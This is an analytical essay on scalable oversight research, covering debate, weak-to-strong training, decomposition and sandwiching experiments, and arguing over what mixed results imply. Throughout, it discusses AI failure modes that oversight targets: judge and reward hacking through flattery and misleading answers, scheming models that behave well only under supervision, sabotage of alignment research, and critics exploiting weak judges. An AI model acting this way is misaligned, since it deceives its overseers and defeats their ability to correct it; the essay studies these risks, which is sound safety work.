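# What mixed and negative experimental results imply for scalable oversight

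## What scalable oversight is and how it is tested

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, whether those are people or weaker AI systems. Supervision here means the labels, scores and critiques that teach a model what its developers want. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as supervision that stays reliable once models reach and then exceed broadly human-level performance. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute have proposed or tested methods for this. The wider research programme, called "the agenda" from here on, is a bet that such methods can be a main part of alignment, the work of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

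Scalable oversight is needed because of how developers train models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works well while raters can tell good behaviour from bad, and gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which raters could not judge reliably. A rater who could not have written the program, and will never read all of it, still has to decide whether the code does what the user asked for, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, and whether it is safe to run. She runs some tests, reads a few files and asks the model to explain the rest. She may well give code with a subtle fault and a clear explanation a better grade than sound code with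 a clumsy explanation.

A few random grading errors would do little harm, but training on the grades strengthens any behaviour that systematic errors reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists some behaviours that grow under such errors, such as flattery, bragging and misleading the user. Winning approval this way, by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right, is called judge hacking. It should get worse as the capability gap widens, meaning as the supervised model gets further ahead of its supervisor.

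*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest, such as picking up a block, the person can show the machine what to do. In harder tasks, such as a robot doing a backflip, the person cannot perform the behaviour but can recognise it. In tasks that are harder still, the person cannot tell good behaviour from bad without help, because the flaws are too subtle. A second AI might point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may any criticism of that criticism. Waiting to see the results is no substitute for such help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) notes that people could judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but that a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

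### Three families of method

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels without correcting the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest the stronger model could still do better than the weaker one. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably already learned to represent whether code follows an instruction, so the labels only have to draw out that knowledge rather than teach the task. However, the stronger model may instead learn to reproduce the weaker model's labels, including the errors, because the training rewards matching them.

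Debate is meant to make the errors rarer. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge reads the exchange and decides which one wins and which loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali looks better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know these facts beforehand or consider every argument about either place, because the exchange follows a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

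Irving and colleagues prove that if two debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) calculation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. A judge who only checks one finished answer can settle problems in NP, a class that theorists believe to be much smaller. For example, if Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, checking every number would take about 2ⁿ tests. Alice instead states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which gives the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about n rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues offer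 this as an analogy and think experiments must determine whether it carries over to human judges and trained models.

The judge in a debate may be a person or a weaker model. The verdict can serve as the answer to the question, or developers can use it as the reward in training, after which the trained model answers without a debate.

Decomposition, also called factored cognition, splits a hard question into parts small enough for a limited supervisor to answer or check. Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments of this kind, and its project page *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. With two levels of delegation, the answer can draw on more than 10,000 quarter-hours of work, although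 nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

Christiano and colleagues turned this into a training method, iterated amplification. A person gets a hard question, such as what the largest risks in a hundred-page design document are. The person asks copies of the model smaller questions about parts of the document and combines their replies into one answer. Researchers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. At first the model's replies are useless, so the person gets right only the questions a person could answer alone. The model learns to answer those easy questions, and can then help the person with slightly harder ones. The method requires that hard questions can be broken into easier ones and that the person can see how to do so.

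### What stands in for what

Nobody can test scalable oversight methods on the case they are meant for, supervising AI that is more capable than people. One reason, which Bowman and colleagues gave in 2022, was that no AI yet exceeded people across the board. Progress since then has weakened that reason, but experimenters also need to know the right answers to score a method, and for the tasks that matter here, nobody knows them. Kenton and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that where the right answers are known, developers would simply train on them.

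Every current test is therefore a proxy experiment, in which a setup available today stands in for a human supervising a more capable AI. The experimenter knows the correct answers and puts the supervisor at a disadvantage, which can be done in several ways.

| In the experiment | In the case that matters | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A small model labels data for a large one | People supervise an AI smarter than they are | Size and training |
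| A judge denied a text hears AIs that have read it | A non-expert hears experts | Information |
| A weaker model judges stronger ones on mathematics or logic | A person judges arguments beyond their own skill | Reasoning ability |
| A person gets five minutes with a long story | A supervisor has too little time to check the work | Time |
| A worker gets 15 minutes and one piece of a problem | A limited supervisor handles one part of a large task | Time and context |

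Each substitution makes the experiment less realistic. A small model and a large one tend to have similar architectures and training data, and Kenton and colleagues warned in 2026 that a person judging a superhuman AI might make quite different mistakes from a small model judging a large one. They added that their set-up could be realistic if developers start using each generation of models to judge the next.

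Set-ups with hidden information are popular largely because they are easy to repeat. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual one: the judge has not read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the debaters, who have, can support their case with certified quotations from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that a superhuman AI will probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge, and not only in what it has read. So they added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the subject. In decomposition experiments, the stand-in for the human can be even cruder. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm, and concede that such experiments cannot show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

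Sandwiching is an experimental design that uses human participants. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group works with the model and tries to match the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who speak only one language might use a dictionary to supervise a translation model.

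Bowman and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The non-experts may use the model however they like but may take no help from the experts, including anything experts have already written. They continue until they are confident that the model does the task reliably. The experts then compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have produced. If the result falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can get right at the first attempt with no expert to correct them, since everyone would be in that position with a superhuman system.

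In practice, researchers simplify the sandwiching design. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. For one task, they gave participants five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so even competent readers were non-experts. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the inference behind such tests: if a method lifts a non-expert to expert level, an expert who used it should be able to supervise work above expert level. Sandwiching cannot test this extrapolation, because the design requires experts who know better than the model.

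### How the experiments keep score

Weak-to-strong experiments report the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Three scores go into it: the weak supervisor's own score, the student's score after training on the weak supervisor's labels, and the strong ceiling, which is what the same strong model scores when researchers train it on correct labels. Burns and colleagues define it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

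For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been right, and a negative value means it did worse than the supervisor.

Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60, 62 and 64 also give 0.5, although the student has gained only two points. PGR also depends on which models researchers choose as the endpoints. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues uses different endpoints from Burns and colleagues. Its lower endpoint is a model trained on the verdicts of an AI judge without debate, and its upper endpoint is a model trained on verified answers. Its PGR therefore measures what debate adds to an AI judge and isn't comparable to a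 PGR from Burns and colleagues.

Debate experiments report judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. This number means little without a comparison, and the most basic comparison is the direct-answer baseline, the judge's accuracy with no AI help. If debate does not beat this baseline, it has not helped the judge. When the set-up hides a text from the judge, Kenton and colleagues (2024) measure the baseline twice, once without the text and once with it. The first figure is the judge's starting point. The second is the judge's accuracy with full information, and comparing it with accuracy after debate shows how much is lost when the information has to pass through debaters.

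The other comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge, who can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. The 2024 study uses assigned consultancy to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so the same judge matches the consultant's accuracy, scoring 85 per cent if the consultant is right 85 per cent of the time.

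This makes assigned consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat and open consultancy a much harder one. It also means that judges may score highly under open consultancy just by deferring to the consultant. An overseer is useful on the questions that the AI gets wrong, so an average over all questions can mislead. Kenton and colleagues also report judge accuracy separately for the questions where the consultant chose the wrong answer.

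Judge accuracy is also a proxy when the purpose is training. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers prompted finished models to argue but did not train them on the judge's verdicts. They treat the accuracy of those verdicts as an indication of how well the verdicts would work as a reward. A model that has learned over thousands of rounds of training what fools the judge might argue very differently.

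### What "the agenda works" can mean

People who disagree about whether scalable oversight works may have different claims in mind. The most modest claim is that it improves the training signal for present models. Kenton and colleagues studied this claim in 2026 experiments in which a weaker Gemini model judged a stronger one during training, and they examined whether adding a critic produced a better-trained model. Researchers can test this claim almost directly, as long as they hold back an answer key for scoring.

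A more ambitious claim is that the methods suffice for AI at or somewhat above human level, including AI that does alignment research. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company, where debate training is meant to keep it from sabotaging the research, for example with false results. They assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman and that a few mistakes do little damage. Their argument also requires that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough and that debaters do not hold back winning strategies during training. It also requires a form of debate in which nobody can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find.

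Stopping at that level can make sense if the AI then helps with the next one. Burns and colleagues describe this as bootstrapping, in which people align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and so on. Researchers have begun to hand over alignment work to AI on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong training, with PGR as their score. This was possible because PGR gave the agents a number to improve. Most alignment research has no such measure, and Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), warns that the ideas of such systems may in time become very hard for people to verify. People would then have the same difficulty grading alignment research as grading the million lines of code.

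The strongest claim is that oversight works however capable the AI becomes. Irving and colleagues come close to this when they hypothesize that optimal play in debate yields honest information far beyond what the judge could work out. The PSPACE theorem describes the idealized case.

A result can affect one of these claims and not the others. If a judge model follows debates badly because it was never trained to read them, that counts against debate as a training signal for present models, at least until someone trains a better judge, but it is barely relevant to a hypothesis about optimal play. If someone proved that, for an important class of questions, refuting a lie is vastly harder than telling one, the boldest claim would be in serious trouble for those questions, but a company could still use debate to train its next model on competition mathematics. A method that works up to a slightly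 superhuman level and then fails would refute the boldest claim, but its failure would matter much less to a developer if trustworthy AI systems had taken over research on the problem by then.

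## The case that the results count against the agenda

Sceptics give four arguments that the mixed results are worse for scalable oversight than they look. The arguments are separate, so someone could accept that companies are bad at splitting up hard thinking and still expect debate to work.

### The tests were the easy case

Sceptics point out that proxy experiments are in several ways easier than supervising superhuman AI. The models cooperate with the researchers, so a debater defends a false answer because it was told to, not to protect a plan of its own. The researchers have an answer key, so they can tell when the judge is wrong. The gap in ability between judge and debaters is also modest, often no more than the gap between a large model and a smaller one. If oversight gets harder as these conditions disappear, present gains are roughly the most anyone should expect later. A method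 that helps judges a little now would help less, or not at all, when a person faces a far more capable AI that is trying to deceive them.

In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Joe Collman makes a related argument about the Google DeepMind study that Kenton and colleagues posted to the Alignment Forum on 8 July 2024. His main worry is scheming, in which an AI behaves well under supervision while pursuing other goals, and he doubts that debate addresses it. He expects that before research on debate produces a method that works, it will produce one that appears to work and then fails catastrophically. He also knows of no research likely to reveal when debate would fail in this way. He leaves open the possibility that debate could help automate alignment research.

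Rohin Shah, one of the study's authors, replied that, as far as he could see, this reasoning would count against alignment work in general. As this reply suggests, Collman's worry depends little on the results. He fears a method that passes its tests and then fails, so excellent results in 2024 would not have reassured him much, and mediocre ones should not have alarmed him much further. The easy-case argument, however, depends on the gains being weak.

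Critics of the UK AI Security Institute's debate agenda raise a problem that experiments scored against known answers do not test. The Institute's researchers assume that human judgments are usually right on familiar kinds of question. Advanced AI may confront people with unfamiliar ones, including philosophical questions, on which people easily accept bad arguments and are slow to abandon them. The critics doubt that formal theories can make up for this weakness, because proposed solutions to philosophical problems have often seemed good until flaws were found. Researchers on the agenda hope to design debates that report uncertainty when a question is too unlike familiar ones. They concede that overseers would then be unable to use some of what the AI knows, and that the method would not be competitive if this happened on too many important questions.

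For the easy-case argument to work, the help that judges get must shrink, or at least not grow, as debaters become more capable. According to a summary by Zac Kenton, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #72* (2024), researchers in the 2024 study rated debaters by how often they beat one another. Judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but only on tasks that hid a text from the judge. The lack of a trend on the other tasks is disappointing for anyone who hopes that better debaters will expose each other's lies, but it isn't the decline that the sceptics need. The tests were also harder than the real case in one respect, since nobody had trained the debaters to win or the judges to follow a debate.

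How much a scheming AI could get away with during training also matters. Fabien Roger, replying to Collman, expects debate to be adequate against schemers slightly smarter than people, as long as rare failures are tolerable. He reasons that even a schemer has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, because training would remove other behaviour. He makes an exception for tasks where the model might never try the behaviour that training is supposed to strengthen. To rebut him, a sceptic has to show that such tasks are common, that rare failures are disastrous, or that the capability gap will be much larger than he assumes.

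### The set-up supplied the gains

In the 2024 study, debate beat the direct-answer baseline when the judge could not read the source text. On the other tasks it had a small advantage or none. Sceptics attribute the larger gain to the debaters giving back some of the information that the set-up withholds. A judge who has not read a story will usually do better after two readers have quoted it to her, even if she has no idea which of them is honest. When she can see everything the debaters see, debate can help only by improving her reasoning, and most of the gain disappears. Sceptics think the smaller gains better predict how debate would work with a superhuman AI, which would reason better than its judge as well as know more.

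Mowshowitz draws a harsher lesson from the same study. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the study's stronger models, was not trying to deceive anyone, so he expected a weaker judge to be less accurate if it did anything other than trust Gemini's answer. He concludes that it is extremely hard to get a judge to do better than trusting the stronger model, and that this trust "breaks down catastrophically when you need the judge the most". He also complains that the paper leaves out how much compute the methods use. An estimate he got from the AI model Claude was that debate uses eight to ten times as much compute as asking the judge directly, without counting the debaters' larger size. The extra compute matters less if developers use debate only in training.

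Some arithmetic shows why trust is so hard to beat. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the stronger model gets 90 per cent of them right. A judge who always agrees with it scores 90. A more careful judge overturns half of the model's wrong answers, but by mistake she also overturns a tenth of its right ones. She gains 5 points and loses 9, which leaves her with 86. In general, she beats blind trust only if

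c / f > p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right, c is the share of its wrong answers that she overturns, and f is the share of its right answers that she overturns. When the model is right 90 per cent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99 per cent, the figure is ninety-nine times.

Now suppose the model starts giving false answers to half the questions. The trusting judge's score drops to 50, while the careful judge scores 70 if her error rates stay the same. Careful judging now adds 20 points, although it looked like wasted effort when the model was honest.

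This supports Mowshowitz's warning about trust, but it also means that average accuracy with an honest model is weak evidence of how much debate would help with a dishonest one. Kenton's summary describes the same trade-off. When a consultant chose its own answer and got it wrong, the judge very often followed it, and judges in debates did better. When the chosen answer was right, judges did a bit worse in debates. Mowshowitz's pessimism would be justified if debate's advantage on wrong answers disappeared against a model that deceives on purpose and chooses when to do so. The 2024 experiments cannot settle whether it would, because their models argued as instructed.

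The claim that debate merely passes on hidden text is easier to test, and newer evidence counts against it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that it improved on the baselines once the judge was capable enough. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6.

A sceptic can still argue that debate works only when the judge's competence is above some threshold. This counts against the agenda only if the threshold rises with the debaters' ability, so that people eventually fall below it. If the threshold is fixed, for example at the competence needed to follow a careful argument, people may already be above it and stay there however capable the debaters become. An experiment that uses a judge model one release older than the debaters can't distinguish these possibilities. Testing whether the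 threshold rises would mean keeping the same judge while the debaters improve.

### Organisations already split up thinking

John Wentworth thinks the relevant evidence is much older than these experiments. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), he argues that companies and other organisations have strong incentives to divide up hard thinking well but mostly do it badly. The post is openly one-sided, and Wentworth writes that his considered opinions are usually kinder. Its argument still deserves a careful answer, because it would explain why Ought's human experiments disappointed and would give reason to expect the same from their successors.

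Wentworth mainly criticizes decomposition with unlimited levels of delegation, which he calls an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, whereas everyone in the imagined one would be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. He thinks the real obstacle is a shortage of good interfaces, meaning ways to divide a problem so that people can work on one part without knowing much about the rest. Assembly lines and markets in interchangeable goods have them, but for many other problems nobody has found a good division, and people working on separate parts miss important considerations.

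Wentworth thinks more delegation doesn't solve this. A manager who cannot tell an expert from a convincing fraud probably cannot tell who could advise her on it either. A manager who explains a task badly may get an excellent solution to the wrong problem, which he says happens all the time in software engineering. Aligning AI by decomposition would mean repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller parts, and one part that people cannot split without missing something crucial could ruin the whole result.

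Wentworth applies the same reasoning to sandwiching, where a non-expert works with a model that knows more. He expects a business owner with legal expertise to end up with a much better contract than an owner who knows what she wants but relies on a lawyer for the law. He also reports from his own experience that a product designer who can program does far better than one who has to work through an engineer. His only comment on debate is a joke comparing it to an extremely long jury trial.

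The contract example proves less than Wentworth needs. The owner and her lawyer may not do as well as an owner with legal training, but they will surely write a better contract than the owner could write alone. In the experiments' terms, the lawyer closes part of the gap. Wentworth's evidence is about whether help can bring a non-expert all the way to expert level, and it does little to weaken the more modest claim that such help improves supervision.

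The analogy between firms and AI is also imperfect. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of firms to employees having careers and interests of their own, whereas copies of one model could in principle share a single aim. Wentworth doesn't think a shared aim would be enough, because the start-ups he worked in, with about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. Even people who agree on everything need to find out what a task costs and who did it well. Firms also have to teach their methods to each new employee, while developers could design an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepts this difference, but adds that if the plan depends on such procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority.

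Large firms achieve things that no individual could. Wentworth agrees that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person can, but he doubts they could if none of them ever handled more than a small piece of the work. An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten who constantly explain things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The engineer predicted that the project would collapse if such a team were replaced with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

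Wentworth's argument holds if some essential part of alignment is too big for any one helper and can't be divided well. That is quite plausible when the helpers are people with 15 minutes each. It is less plausible when a helper is an AI that can take in the whole problem, but then the person at the top has to judge an answer to a problem she has never taken in as a whole. Debate is less exposed to this difficulty because the debaters, rather than the judge, look for the weak part of an argument. Some of the difficulty returns with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

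### The claims keep shrinking

Wentworth also criticizes the method. He writes that newer proposals mostly add boxes and arrows to the diagram, presumably until people no longer notice that the proposals resemble something that already fails in practice. He immediately admits that this was probably too harsh, but a philosophical theory would turn the complaint into a proper argument.

The theory comes from Imre Lakatos, a twentieth-century philosopher of science. Lakatos held that a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory, because theories predict very little without extra assumptions. For example, Newton's laws predict what an astronomer will see tonight only when combined with assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets. Lakatos therefore assessed whole research programmes, as Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*.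 A programme is a series of theories with a shared hard core, which researchers refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions, which they change when predictions fail.

*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) illustrates this with an imaginary planet that strays slightly from its predicted orbit. A Newtonian proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on it. If telescopes find nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet. If a satellite finds no cloud, he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

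Lakatos saw nothing wrong with such persistence in itself. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict facts that earlier versions and rival programmes would not have predicted, and if some of those predictions come true. One of his examples was the return of Halley's comet when and where Newtonian calculations had placed it. He called a programme degenerating if its changes predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. He considered Marxism degenerating because Marxists explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had broken out in industrially backward Russia.

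In scalable oversight, the hard core would be the belief that a limited supervisor with the right kind of help can supervise a more capable AI. The belt would be the assumptions about which judges, tasks and training to use. A sceptic could point to a series of retreats to more modest goals. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped for honest answers far beyond the judge's reach. Sam Bowman, in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), wanted answers that people can trust, even if some questions stay out of reach. Shah told Collman that he usually thinks about scaling up to the point of human obsolescence rather than to superintelligence. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues made their case only for a slightly superhuman agent.

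Lakatos's work on mathematics shows where repeatedly narrowing a claim to exclude exceptions can lead. Euler's formula says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is two. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, so its defenders can restrict it to solids without holes. If they do this for every exception, they are left claiming only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. The claim that debate helps would become just as empty if its defenders excluded every kind of question on which it failed.

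The history doesn't support the charge of retreat very well. Bowman gave his talk in December 2023, seven months before the DeepMind study came out, so he cannot have been retreating from its results. Irving and colleagues had said from the start that experiments would have to test their theory. Shah has not abandoned the larger ambition either, since he thinks the approach could plausibly extend to superintelligence if powerful AI systems eventually take over the judge's role. Researchers can sensibly choose a nearer target without having failed at a more ambitious one.

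To support the charge, a sceptic would have to show that the adjustments have led to no new predictions that came true. At least one result may be a counterexample. After the 2024 study, Kenton named the lack of training as a limitation and proposed training debaters on the judge's verdicts. The 2026 study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then found that debate training reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. Whether this counts as progressive depends on how surprising it was, since a sceptic could say that almost any critic would help a weak judge a little.

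Even a degenerating programme can recover, as Lakatos insisted. Copernicus's theory implied small shifts in the stars' positions, but astronomers lacked instruments good enough to detect them until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published it. Developers who need to supervise the next generation of AI cannot wait that long, which gives sceptics a practical reason to be less patient than Lakatos was.

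The capability threshold that Elasky and colleagues report would make a fairer test. So far it only describes existing results, but researchers could use it to predict where debate will help or fail with untested pairs of judges and debaters. If those predictions failed and the researchers simply moved the threshold to fit, the sceptics would have a clear case of degeneration.

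## The case that the results count only against current experiments

Defenders of the agenda answer the sceptics in two ways. Some say the experiments were poor tests, so disappointing results reflect the models and set-ups of the time more than the idea of oversight. Others mostly accept the results but say that oversight only has to work until AI can take over the research. People often give both answers at once, but the two answers defend different claims and have different weaknesses.

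### What a failed test refutes

The first answer rests on the Duhem problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in the early twentieth century. Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* makes the same point as Lakatos about extra assumptions, and concludes that a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false, but not which.

One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny, fast particles. Combined with Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. Duhem thought it rash to give up the idea of particles on this evidence, because the mistake might be in the assumptions about forces. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has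 to work out from the symptoms which organ is ill, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine every wheel.

Debate rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a limited judge who hears both sides will judge better. To predict that a particular judge model will score higher after a debate, researchers must also assume that the debaters argue well, that the judge can follow them and that the questions leave room for improvement. If the score doesn't rise, any of these assumptions could be false.

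How much the core idea should suffer depends on how confident people were in the other assumptions. Suppose a researcher gives the core idea a 60 per cent chance of being true and, independently, gives the judge model a 90 per cent chance of being good enough for the experiment. To keep the sums simple, suppose debate helps if both are true and never helps otherwise. If the experiment fails, the chance that the core idea is true becomes

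h(1 − a) / (1 − ha)

where h is her earlier confidence in the idea and a is her earlier confidence in the judge. The result is 13 per cent, which is a heavy blow. If she had given the judge only a 20 per cent chance, the result would be 55 per cent, and the failure would hardly matter. But she has to use the confidence she had before the experiment. The failure by itself lowers her confidence in the judge only from 90 per cent to 78, so if she now puts it at 20 she is making an excuse.

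### The parts that defenders blame

Kenton and colleagues give as their first reason for staying optimistic that the debaters in their 2024 study were not trained. They point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after debaters have trained on the judge's verdicts until their strategies settle. The guarantee does not cover a model that was only prompted to argue, which may miss the best reply to a lie.

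One of the study's authors said much the same in reply to Mowshowitz. The author said Mowshowitz's conclusion about trust was probably too strong, because the results were mixed and involved no training. The team cared more about training, but training is slow and expensive, so it first ran experiments without training to learn which tasks and comparisons were worth using. The author also rejected the excuse that the stronger model was honest, replying that debate should in theory help even when no model is trying to deceive. On that view, weak gains with honest models count against debate unless something else was wrong with the experiment.

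Defenders also attribute the results to the models acting as judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune models mainly to answer questions directly, since users ask questions and most benchmarks consist of them, and that models are much less familiar with judging debates. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, had the impression that the debaters' arguments were quite good but that the models were not very good at judging them.

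A later experiment gives this some support. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers available. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it learned slowly when it had to convince an untrained judge model of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy to learn from. Under either explanation, the critic could learn to identify the right verdict but had trouble convincing the judge, which fits the complaint about judges better than a complaint about critics.

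Defenders say the models in older experiments were too weak. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, wrote in a 2023 forum discussion, *Linkpost introducing superalignment*, that his main regret about decomposition was having worked on it prematurely with GPT-3. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues recount in 2024 that earlier researchers had found debate effective with strong human debaters, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Changing the debaters changed the result, so in that case the experimenters came close to isolating the faulty part, which Duhem's doctor cannot do. The excuse was reasonable for GPT-3, but it gets harder to believe with every generation of models, and a defender who still offers it should say how capable a debater has to be.

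Another complaint is that some experiments use saturated tasks, on which models already do so well that they have little room to improve. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues made this complaint about a study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics and found that the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. The starting model had nearly mastered the problems, both as solver and as judge. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). For their own experiments, Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems so that they wouldn't have to limit the model's reasoning.

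Finally, a defender could point out that some consultants had to defend false answers. This helps the defence only as a complaint about realism, because those consultants make assigned consultancy easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede in 2024. A model in training would usually argue for an answer it expected to win with, so an experimenter who assigns it a false one learns little about which answer it would have picked. Rohin Shah, who worked on both studies, ran into this problem while explaining debate in a forum exchange. He first said that debaters have an incentive to say which output is better, then agreed that this is wrong if someone assigns them their sides. The hope is then only that the argument brings out enough information for the judge to choose well.

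### When blaming a part is fair

Researchers can blame any failed result on something other than the core idea. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, warns against treating what is logically possible as if it were reasonable. One failed debate experiment can't rule out that the judge was incompetent, but that doesn't make it reasonable to blame the judge.

Astronomers have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong to blame a failed prediction on an assumption other than the theory being tested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain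 an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the oddity remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

Proposing Vulcan was no less reasonable than proposing Neptune. In both cases, astronomers named the assumption they thought was false and described something that observers could look for. A defence of this kind is fair even if it turns out to be wrong. It becomes ad hoc if its supporters name no particular fault, or if they answer each failed search with a new reason why nobody found anything. (Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes applies the same idea to a whole series of changes.)

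Shah and his co-authors come closest to meeting this standard. In 2024, they listed three gaps between the experiments and the theory. Debate did not help judges on questions where they could see everything. Stronger debaters helped only a little, and the authors thought this benefit would have to grow for debate to succeed in the long run. Debate also did much worse than showing the judge the hidden text, when theory suggested it should do about as well. They blamed the judges and said they would train judge models to be better stand-ins for people, then train the debaters, and check whether the gaps closed. This defence would have failed if trained judges still gained nothing from debates on questions where they could see everything.

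So far the published evidence covers only part of that test. Debate training reduced reward hacking in 2026, but the researchers kept the judge frozen and measured how well the trained model solved problems rather than whether the three gaps had closed. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their colleagues have spent most of their effort on debate experiments they have not yet published.

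The complaint about saturated tasks is weaker. Kenton and colleagues offered it after the fact to explain Wells and colleagues' result, and their own experiments differed in several ways, including the models and the training method. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the problems were hard enough to avoid saturation, but the critic still soon won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge, until the researchers limited its words. Critics can therefore learn to exploit a judge on unsaturated tasks too. Saturation may have worsened Wells and colleagues' result, but it can't be the whole explanation.

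Trusting the theory too much is also a risk. One forum critic complained that debate had spent six years as an idea before somebody tried it and found that it didn't work as expected. A member of the DeepMind team answered that he still basically believed the original theory and that the experiments showed what had to change for practice to match it. He disagreed fairly strongly with simply improving whatever works. His view is a good reason to run another experiment, but if every failure only shows that practice has yet to catch up with theory, no experiment can count against the theory. Anyone who takes this view should say how well trained the judges and debaters would have to be before a failure did count.

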